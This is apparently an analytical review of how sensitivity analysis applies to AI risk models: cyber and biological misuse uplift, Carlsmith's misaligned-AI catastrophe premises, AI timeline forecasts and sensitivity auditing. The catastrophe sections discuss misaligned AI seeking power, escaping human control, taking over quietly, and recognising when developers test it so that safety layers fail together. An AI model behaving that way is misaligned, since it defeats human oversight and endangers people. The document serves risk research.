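To get percentages, the researchers divide each value by the sum of all four, ignoring any minus signs in the sum. Suppose AI doubles the number of actors, raises attempts per actor by half, triples the success probability and leaves damage unchanged. Harm then rises ninefold:

| Factor | Gain | Logarithm of gain | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2 | 0.69 | 32% |
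| Attempts per actor | 1.5 | 0.41 | 18% |
| Success probability | 3 | 1.10 | 50% |
| Damage per attack | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These shares divide up a change in means, not the output's variance, so damage per attack could be the most uncertain factor and still have a share of 0%.

The percentages also don't show the size of the uplift. Gains of 1.02, 1.01, 1.03 and 1 would give shares of 33%, 17%, 50% and 0%, almost the same as in the table, although harm would rise by only 6%.

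The researchers hope defenders will use the models to focus on where AI helps attackers most. The shares can show where old defences may no longer be enough, but not how much a new defence would reduce harm. Because the model only multiplies its inputs, halving any factor would halve the harm, even if that factor's share of the uplift is 0%.

### No consistent driver

With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated harm is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing has the largest uplift. No factor dominates across the scenarios, and one that accounts for most of the uplift in one scenario may have a small or even negative share in another. The number of attempts per actor never has the largest share. The simulated experts reasoned that attacking more often raises the risk of detection by law enforcement and requires more infrastructure.

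Murray and colleagues used the same method to divide the change in success probability among the stages of an attack. In their summary, they list execution, impact (such as encrypting the victim's files) and initial access as the stages that gain most. In the detailed results, they also include lateral movement (spreading through a network) and privilege escalation (gaining greater access rights). The pattern isn't consistent here either, because initial access has a negative share in some scenarios.

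The ranking of stages depends partly on how the researchers set up the models. A stage that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by at most a factor of 1.18, whereas one that succeeds 20% of the time can improve by a factor of five. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask the experts about stages at or above 85%. In some models they also set reconnaissance and the preparation of tools to 100% and counted any improvement in them toward later stages. For example, if AI helps an attacker prepare malware that antivirus software misses, the improvement counts toward execution.

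Murray and colleagues also calculated Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much learning an input's value shifts the output's whole distribution. They report that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty about harm, so delta doesn't identify one factor to study first.

The sampling method may make the deltas more alike because each Monte Carlo draw takes all its values from a single expert. If one expert gives high figures for everything, knowing the value of one factor gives information about the others. The modellers assume that the factors are independent within each expert's estimates. Discussing *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, one of them calls this assumption limiting and explains that adding correlations would mean asking the experts for even more estimates.

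Delta can also miss rare catastrophes, as it did when the product model included a small chance that harm would be 100 times higher. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have this kind of long tail, and they think modelling the tail separately would improve the estimates.

### Simulated and human experts

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, and the human estimates imply a far larger uplift, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI.

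A gap this large could change which factor ranks first. Suppose the gains in the table came from simulated experts, and human experts would have put all three quantities 3.3 times higher, which is what a 70% shortfall means. Harm would rise by a factor of 333 instead of 9, and the shares would become:

| Factor | Simulated experts | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 32% | 33% |
| Attempts per actor | 18% | 28% |
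| Success probability | 50% | 19% |
| Damage per attack | 0% | 21% |

The 70% gap is an extreme case because it was the largest. Still, the finding that attempts per actor never ranks first comes mostly from scenarios that no human panel estimated, so it is weak evidence of what human experts would conclude.

Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025 was below the baseline for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suggest that some of the negative shares may also come from the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

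A narrower range can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For quantities, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6. Suppose baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million, with limits of $0.1 million and $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.35 million. Suppose a simulated expert's estimate with AI has a higher most likely value, $1.2 million, but limits of $0.5 million and $3 million. The mean falls to $1.38 million, so the gain, the ratio of the new mean to the old, is 0.59. Using that figure in the earlier example would change damage's share of the uplift from 0% to −19%, even though the most likely damage rose. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by asking experts how many times higher or lower each factor would be with AI and applying the answer to the baseline distribution.

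The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could complete a harder task. This makes no sense, because they had been told that such an AI could complete all the easier tasks too.

The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor. Experts should arguably give wider ranges when their answers are far from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Nobody knows the true values, so agreement with the human panel doesn't show that the simulated experts are accurate.

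Supporters of using language models as simulated experts emphasise their low cost. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that the models may have absorbed enough technical knowledge to give useful probabilities, and that they are cheap, fast and reproducible enough to supply thousands of estimates. The low cost would also let analysts repeat the whole attribution with different prompts and simulated experts to check whether the ranking of factors stays the same.

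### AI capabilities since October 2025

SaferAI's "state of the art" setting dates from October 2025. It assumes an AI that can match the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench (55% of attempted tasks solved) and of an agent running OpenAI's o3 on BountyBench (12.5% solved). By July 2026, the best Cybench score was about 93%, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They excluded Cybench from their own model because it could no longer distinguish the leading systems.

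SaferAI's researchers also modelled a "saturated" setting, in which an AI can complete nearly all the tasks on both tests. To convert a Cybench score into a setting, they rank the test's 42 tasks by difficulty and assume that the AI solves the easiest ones. If the 93% covers the whole test, it corresponds to the 39th task, one place beyond the task that defines the saturated setting. For factors linked to Cybench, the saturated results are therefore a better guide to the AI of 2026. This is less clear for factors linked to BountyBench, because its public leaderboard was already out of date in 2025. In the saturated setting, estimated harm is higher than with the AI of late 2025, the attributions are less extreme, and there is still no dominant factor.

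Tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network give more direct evidence about the probability of success. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps and never finished the attack in 15 attempts. Of the models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. These controlled tests don't measure how often real attacks succeed.

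### Other cyber models

Anterola and colleagues also built their own model of cyber harm, with ten types of attack spread over five levels of attacker skill. In this model, AI increases the number of attacks, and it also increases the chance of success for all but the two most skilled levels. Harm per successful attack stays fixed, so by assumption it contributes nothing to the uplift. The model's estimate is $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if the public has access to an AI as capable as Mythos Preview.

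About 73% of this total comes from the two least skilled levels, through phishing, email fraud and common malware. The researchers call this result a modelling choice, because they adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to match an estimate that cybercrime would cause $500 billion of harm a year without AI. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Range | Extra harm per year |
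|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm without AI | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Share of the extra low-skill harm that AI defences prevent | 75% to 0% | $31 billion to $68 billion |

The first row follows from the researchers' statement that every dollar figure rises in proportion to harm without AI. The assumed level of that harm has the larger effect, but it only sets the scale, so we learn nothing about AI from it. The model uses single values instead of distributions, so it gives no variance shares or deltas.

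To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions on access would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the AI to about 1.5% of its level with public access. This switching value would be about 7% at one end of the range for harm without AI and about 0.7% at the other. Nobody has measured whether current restrictions reduce exposure to any of these levels. With public access, the estimated extra harm exceeds the $1 billion limit across the whole range.

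Another approach ranks the steps of an attack by the resources they require. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who treat any step requiring at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. A step could rank high on this measure even if AI hardly changed its chance of success.

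*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to decide when cyber risk becomes intolerable, with evidence from benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, compares this proposal with SaferAI's approach and finds no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Several of its authors also worked on SaferAI's models.

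### Biological and terrorist misuse

Some of the most prominent numbers for biological weapons are forecasts of the final risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question was about 2028, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The forecast estimates how much these capabilities together would raise the risk, but not how much of the fivefold increase would come from more attempts, more successes or deadlier attacks.

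Estimates by Righetti, and by Halstead and Righetti, isolate a single input. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, one of the questions is how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) breaks the risk into factors. It uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of success for each step in a language model's answers about making a biological weapon. It then multiplies these probabilities and weights successes by casualty figures from historical data. A cumulative version uses 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in 2017. Because this number is the same for every AI system, doubling it would double every cumulative score, and it can't explain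 why one system scores higher than another.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They assign no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each, because they consider the evidence too thin to support a limit on risk. They explain that some stages mainly require information, which language models can supply, while others require materials or practical skill. Even a large improvement in the information stages may hardly raise the overall chance of success if the other stages remain very unlikely to succeed.

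On a log scale, the same improvement would look decisive. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 10% to 90%, and all the later stages together succeed one time in 10,000. The overall chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. SaferAI's method would attribute 100% of the uplift to planning, however unlikely the later stages were to succeed. Whether the extra 8 in 100,000 matters depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success, and the biological model includes neither.

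A model's structure can also make a stage look harder than it is. An attacker may have several ways to obtain a dangerous agent, and if three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. A model that includes only one route would understate the risk and overstate how much AI could help by improving that route.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses verbal ratings instead of numbers for catastrophic terrorism. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, but sees only a "realistic possibility" that it would make attacks more severe. AI-enabled coordination is rated a "realistic possibility" for all three factors. The paper attributes the expected increase in harm mainly to the spread of AI capabilities and to AI-assisted planning. Its ratings express how likely AI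 is to raise each factor, not by how much, so an analyst can't use them to calculate shares of the uplift.

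## What drives estimates of catastrophe from misaligned AI

There are no records of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Analysts therefore can't take baselines from past events, as they can from past attacks when they model AI misuse. Almost every input is somebody's judgment, and the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst divides the problem into parts.

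### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known breakdown comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 as the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Multiple if certain | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
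| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

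The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith did not publish the last two columns, which are simple arithmetic on his figures. Each multiple is 1 divided by the premise's probability, which is the premise's risk achievement worth.

Every premise has an elasticity of 1, as in the product model, but the multiples differ. The estimate could rise most through the difficulty of alignment and the chance of disempowerment. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures but considers disempowerment certain would get 12.8%. Treating the last premise as certain would barely change the estimate.

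The multiples don't show how far the estimate could fall or which probabilities are most in doubt. A premise at 40% might rest on much better evidence than one at 80%.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Several changes could produce that doubling, and they would suggest different priorities for research. He might have raised either of the 40% premises to 80%, or both of them to 57%. Raising the first two premises to 100% would also bring the total to 9.9%.

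### Putting disagreement into the model

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The median of their overall estimates was about 9%, but the estimates varied enormously.

In 2022 a health economist tested how such disagreement affects the total. They surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions were about an AI escaping human control, on the assumption that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task. When the economist ignored the disagreement, the answers implied a risk of 18.7%.

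The economist then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply them and repeat this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to argue that the apparent absence of alien civilisations is unsurprising. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds came to a risk of 1.6%, and the economist concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

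Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of summary, since the simple average of the 5,000 products was still around 15%. To see why an average and a median can differ, suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. Each premise averages 60%, so the average product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The median product is only 2.0%, because one or two low values make a product small and high values can't make up for them.

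Someone deciding whether to bet on a catastrophe should use the average risk. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0% or 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, even though neither possibility has that risk. The spread is still useful to a funder who could find out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world, and the economist recommended paying to find out.

A team of modellers made the same point in 2023 with an interactive version of Carlsmith's model. They replaced each probability with a distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers, then widened the distributions while holding their medians fixed. When they started from Carlsmith's own figures, the median estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed.

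The direction of the effect depends on how the analyst frames the question. Some researchers think catastrophe is the default and humanity survives only if several things all go right. If the six probabilities in the example were chances of success, the average chance of survival would be 4.7% and the median 2.0%. The same uncertainty would then make the typical result look worse instead of better.

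A more serious weakness is that both analyses drew the answers to different premises independently. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned AI would be hard to stop. In the example, suppose half of the experts give 90% for every premise and the other half give 30%. The first group's product is 53%, the second's is 0.07%, and the average is 27%. Drawing the answers independently cuts that average to 4.7%. The economist acknowledged that the method breaks down when answers are correlated, and the 2023 team noted that real correlations are probably not zero.

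### Which premises separate low estimates from high ones

The economist also used a form of factor mapping, comparing the simulations that gave a risk below 3% with those that gave a risk above 35%. The two groups differed most clearly in their answers for the chance that an AI seeking power would go on to disempower humanity, and for the chance that people would deliberately direct an AI to cause extinction, which the survey separated from loss of control. The difficulty of alignment also mattered, because hardly any high-risk simulation used an answer of 20% or less for the premise that alignment is hard.

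Disempowerment also accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' totals. The 14 respondents who described themselves as full or marginal experts put the chance of failing to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave probabilities spread almost evenly from 0% to 100% that the technology would be feasible in time, but they nearly agreed that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The 2022 survey couldn't have identified feasibility as a driver because it assumed AGI would be invented.

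Disempowerment therefore ranks near the top both for how far its probability could rise and for how well it separates low estimates from high ones, while the last premise matters little on any comparison. These comparisons are weaker evidence than Sobol indices or Shapley effects would be, but those require a joint distribution of the answers, which can't be reliably estimated from a few dozen self-selected respondents.

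### When the structure changes

The analysis so far keeps Carlsmith's six steps and varies only their probabilities. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps at all, and their totals are missing from the comparison. The measured spread therefore leaves out part of the disagreement.

Participants in a 2023 workshop on the interactive model proposed splitting its alignment premise in two, one part for whether anyone builds a misaligned system and the other for how hard it is to build an aligned one. They argued that even if alignment is hard, some developers may manage it, and their aligned systems could help defend against the misaligned ones. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to average over worlds with and without such defenders. The participants also found it awkward that the model requires a stage of very costly damage before a takeover, since an AI might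 gain power quietly and legally.

The health economist's second essay changed the structure of Carlsmith's model by adding time. The original treats each premise as something that either happens or doesn't, so it can't represent a solution to alignment that arrives a few years late. The new model is a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. The computer draws a date for each step from the survey answers and records which outcome comes first.

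With the same survey, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the race gives their answers some weight. The economist held each step's probability at its average to make sure the change came from the structure.

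The comparison shows that one plausible change to the model's structure can alter the estimate by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Varying the six probabilities could never have revealed this. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because the race model assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the risk then drops to zero. The economist thought the original model handled gradual progress better.

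Adding a route to safety lowers an estimate, and adding a route to disaster raises it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has two routes to disaster:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that someone develops transformative AI, p2 the chance that it takes over, p3 the chance that it is misaligned, and p4 the chance that it can't be corrected even though it is aligned. With the second route added, the inputs no longer all have the same elasticity. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the total risk is 14.4%. The elasticity is still 1 for p1 and p2, which are factors in both routes, but 0.67 for p3 and 0.17 for p4. Solving alignment completely would leave a risk of 4.8%, whereas in Carlsmith's single chain it would leave none.

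### Layers of protection that fail together

Some models start from the safeguards instead, and assume that disaster requires all of them to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the results depend on whether the failures are independent. If ten safety techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of some flaw that defeats all ten at once, such as an AI that can recognise when developers are testing it, the risk rises to about 1%, 100 million times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, an input missing from the first calculation.

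AI safety techniques that share a weakness can fail together. Nuclear analysts model this kind of common-cause failure for groups of pumps and valves, and they can estimate it from operating records. AI developers have little beyond judgment to tell them which techniques share a weakness.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" models of risk, responding to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that classifies the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. He argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another.

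Relations between layers can have that effect. For example, someone with no idea whether four layers will hold might give each a 50% chance of failing, for a total risk of 6%. If the first layer's failure raised the others' chance of failing to 70% each, the total would be 17%.

Grossi also names two kinds of uncertainty that affect any such estimate. Option uncertainty is doubt about what a given choice would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possible situations is complete. The second resembles what the NRC calls completeness uncertainty.

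The 2023 modellers tried to allow for such gaps by averaging the model's result with cruder estimates, such as how often past predictions of doom or of transformative technology have come true. The workshop participants suggested giving the two sources equal weight. If the model's estimate were 5% and the estimate from the track record were 0.5%, the result would be 2.75%. The weight is then an influential input itself, and there isn't much evidence for choosing it.

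### Why one parameter moves AI timelines by two decades

Carlsmith's first premise depends on when powerful AI arrives, which forecasters estimate with separate models. One of the most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

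The model extrapolates the time horizon, a measure published by the research organisation METR. An AI has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time. The horizon has been doubling every few months. The model's developers have to decide how long it must be before an AI counts as an automated coder, and one of their estimates is about 130 years of human work.

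They also have to decide whether each doubling will be easier or harder than the last. The "doubling difficulty growth factor" is the progress each doubling takes divided by the progress the previous one took, so a value of 0.9 means each doubling takes 10% less progress than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that changing this one parameter, out of 33, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

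A simplified calculation shows how a small change can matter so much. Going from one hour to 130 working years takes about 18 doublings. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and the underlying rate of progress is steady:

| Growth factor | Time for 18 doublings | Extra time if the present horizon were one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| 1.0 | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
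| 1.1 | 19 years | 18 years |

The factor applies at every doubling, so its effect compounds. With a factor of 0.9, infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months.

The last column shows a strong interaction. With a factor of 0.9, a 60-fold error in measuring today's AI would barely change the forecast, but with a factor of 1.1 it would nearly double the wait. The blogger titotal made a similar objection in 2025 to the team's earlier model, which accompanied its *AI 2027* scenario. When the curve rises to infinity within a few years, the forecast depends mostly on its assumed shape and hardly at all on how capable AI is today.

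The developers' case for an accelerating curve is theoretical. They argue that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, and steady doubling would never make it so. Because this argument is about where the curve ends, it doesn't determine whether the factor over the next few years is 0.9 or 0.99.

One developer also tried steady doubling with his other settings unchanged, which moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the predicted arrival was 2030.

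### What changed between the two models

The team's comparison of its two models is unusually informative about structure. With every parameter at its median, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The developers attribute the difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
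| Less acceleration from AI that helps with AI research | 2 years |
| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year |

The first and last rows, which account for three of the five years, mostly reflect changes to how the model works. Some of these were corrections, since the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The developers say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. A sensitivity analysis of the old model's parameters would have missed most of the effect of these changes, because no parameter represented the limits the model left out.

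The developers don't fully trust the new model's output either. One moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In January 2026 the team corrected an error in its comparison of the two models. The correction slightly delayed the new model's date for a superhuman coder and slowed the projected progress from there to superintelligence.

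### A simpler model with different drivers

Kwa published a model with only eight parameters in February 2026. He considered the AI Futures Model far too sensitive to the time horizon, which he thinks is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. His model leaves out the time horizon and predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

In his model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI can do half the tasks, research staff get through their work twice as fast, and at 99% they get through it 100 times as fast. The share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. The median forecast is that AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in 2032.

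Two parameters delay that date the most:

- **Diminishing returns.** Each time software efficiency doubles, further progress at the same percentage rate needs more research. Kwa's range runs from 1.23 times as much to twice as much.
- **Automation speed.** To raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67.

Kwa varied one parameter at a time but drew the others from their distributions, so the results don't depend on a single baseline. Strongly diminishing returns alone moved the median date only to 2034. Slow automation alone moved it to 2036, but only near the top of its range. Kwa concludes that a later date would need both. The relative importance of staff and computing power made little difference, because both are growing fast.

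Both models put roughly similar milestones in the early 2030s, but they differ on which inputs matter most. This is partly because Kwa deliberately left out accelerating time horizons, so the growth factor can't appear in his ranking. He also spent only about 15 hours on the model and calls its parameter values educated guesses, so its narrow range of dates is less reassuring than it looks.

The developers of the AI Futures Model had already answered a similar complaint about its many parameters. They pointed to their sensitivity analysis, in which a few parameters mattered far more than the rest, and to settings on their website that switch off parts of the model. They also said that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They would have liked to estimate this in other ways too but ran out of time. Trying other methods would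 be a good test, because a forecast that stayed the same under several of them would no longer depend on the growth factor.

### How much timing matters to the risk

The parameter that dominates a timeline model may hardly affect an estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith's first premise has a deadline of 2070. If automated coders arrive at any time from 2028 to 2049 and powerful planning systems follow within 20 years, that premise is true. Even certainty that it is true would raise his estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

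Timing could matter more through the other premises, because an earlier date leaves less time to solve alignment or prepare defences. Carlsmith's product reflects this only if the analyst changes those premises by hand. The race model includes the effect directly, and moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. In policy models, the length of the takeoff can also reverse the advice on when to pause. To learn whether better timeline research would improve risk estimates, a forecaster therefore has to connect the two kinds of model, and the answer will depend on how much safety work the extra years would produce.

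### The newest catastrophe models

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, trace several routes to permanent disaster, including misaligned AI, misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. They count three outcomes as existential, namely extinction, a collapse of civilisation that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their main formula is

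existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens. The second term covers cases such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe has to pass through a stage of enormous damage, so this route is missing.

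The formula also shows that judging a safeguard by a single input, such as Q, can lead someone to reject one that lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, so this route contributes a risk of 1%. A new safeguard prevents two thirds of the recoverable catastrophes and a fifth of the permanent ones. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 3.8% and the risk to 0.8%, but Q also falls, from 90% to 79%, because the safeguard mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes.

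Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probabilities. They state that their framework provides neither calibrated sensitivities nor a ranking of the assumptions that dominate total risk. Sensitivity analysis will be useful, they say, once the separate routes have working models based on evidence. Until then, they suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can stop it once they detect it. Both could replace part of the guess about disempowerment in a model like Carlsmith's.

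Researchers have also prompted AI systems to estimate the total risk directly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 10.2% across 241 language models, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of answers. Estimates varied less among newer models than among older ones.

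The language models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since they were trained on much of the same writing, probably including Carlsmith's. Human experts disagree far more, so using language models in their place would shrink the spread of a catastrophe model's inputs.

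## Sensitivity auditing and policy disputes

If language models supplied narrow ranges for the inputs to a catastrophe model, a sensitivity analysis could rank those inputs correctly, but only within those ranges. Before ranking the inputs, the analyst chooses which output to study, what range to give each input, how to structure the model and what to leave out. A technically sound analysis can mislead if any of these choices is poor.

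The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, had 286 sub-models, and its builders assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found that a chlorine isotope from atmospheric nuclear tests had reached the depth of the repository, so some rainwater must have got there within decades. The revised rate was around three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the old range. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) retell the case in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* and report that the modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Ranking the inputs within the old range could not have revealed that the range itself was wrong.

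Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with models that estimated how often two borrowers would default together. The estimates were based on data from a short period of rising house prices, so joint defaults looked very unlikely. An analyst could have varied the estimate over every value in the data without simulating a fall in prices.

### The seven rules

Sensitivity auditing extends the review to the whole modelling process, including the modellers' motives and the way they frame the question. Saltelli and colleagues want people outside the modelling team to take part, including specialists from other fields and citizens affected by the policy. (The "Latinorum" in their title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man.) Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, use the seven rules as a checklist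 for models and statistics in four fields, and most of these examples are theirs:

1. *Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.* The auditor asks whether the model's complexity suits its purpose and evidence, or mainly makes it harder to challenge. Health economists often use elaborate models of disease when simpler ones are available.
2. *Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.* The auditor lists every assumption, including any that the modellers have forgotten. A Dutch institute calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers found 35 assumptions behind this figure, and the institute's report had not stated all of them.
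3. *Detect garbage in, garbage out.* Here the concern is that someone has understated uncertainty to make a result look firm, or exaggerated it to make a result look worthless. One study of food supply projected that farmland would shrink by 438 million hectares by 2050, although estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by about 20%.
4. *Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.* Modellers should test their weak points before critics do. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, ranks countries by their results. Researchers have called for tests of how much the ranks depend on modelling assumptions, but these calls have gone unanswered.
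5. *Aim for transparency.* Outsiders should be able to rerun the model. The model behind one assessment of European policies on childhood obesity was proprietary, so the public couldn't examine it.
6. *Do the right sums, not just the sums right.* The auditor asks whether the model answers the question that matters and whose concerns it ignores. The food study treated hunger as a technical problem and left out poor countries' weak position in world trade.
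7. *Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.* The analyst should vary all the assumptions together and focus on the result that the policy depends on. Most economic evaluations of nutrition policy change one input at a time.

An auditor who finds 35 assumptions needs to decide which to examine first. Saltelli and colleagues recommend scoring the "pedigree" of each one, meaning the quality of the evidence and methods behind it. For evidence, the scale runs from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. The auditor then starts with the assumptions that have a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result. In the power line study, the assumption ranked most influential was that the lines cause leukaemia at all, which the government had told the institute to assume. The reviewers were most troubled by assumptions hidden in figures the institute had taken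 from other fields. Varying the steps of the institute's own calculation would not have tested these assumptions.

### Varying the modelling choices

Lo Piano and colleagues also describe a more quantitative approach, which they call "modelling of the modelling process". The analyst lists the choices that another competent modeller might have made differently, codes each one as a switch, and runs the model with many combinations of settings. A sensitivity analysis of the switches then shows which choices matter most.

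Suppose modellers could reasonably disagree about three choices in the product model (attempts × success probability × harm per success): the standard deviation of the log of success probability, whether that log is correlated with the log of harm per success, and whether to report the median or the mean. The model is small enough to try every combination of these choices.

| Spread of success probability | Correlation with harm | Median yearly harm | Mean yearly harm |
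|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | $1 million | $5.75 million |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | $1 million | $12.2 million |
| 0.5 | None | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $1 million | $2.7 million |

The same three input medians give headline estimates from $1 million to $12.2 million. If all eight combinations are weighted equally, the choice between median and mean by itself accounts for 71% of the variance on the log scale. The spread accounts for 12%, the correlation for 2%, and interactions for the rest. An analysis of the three inputs would have left out the choice between median and mean, even though it has the most influence on the estimate.

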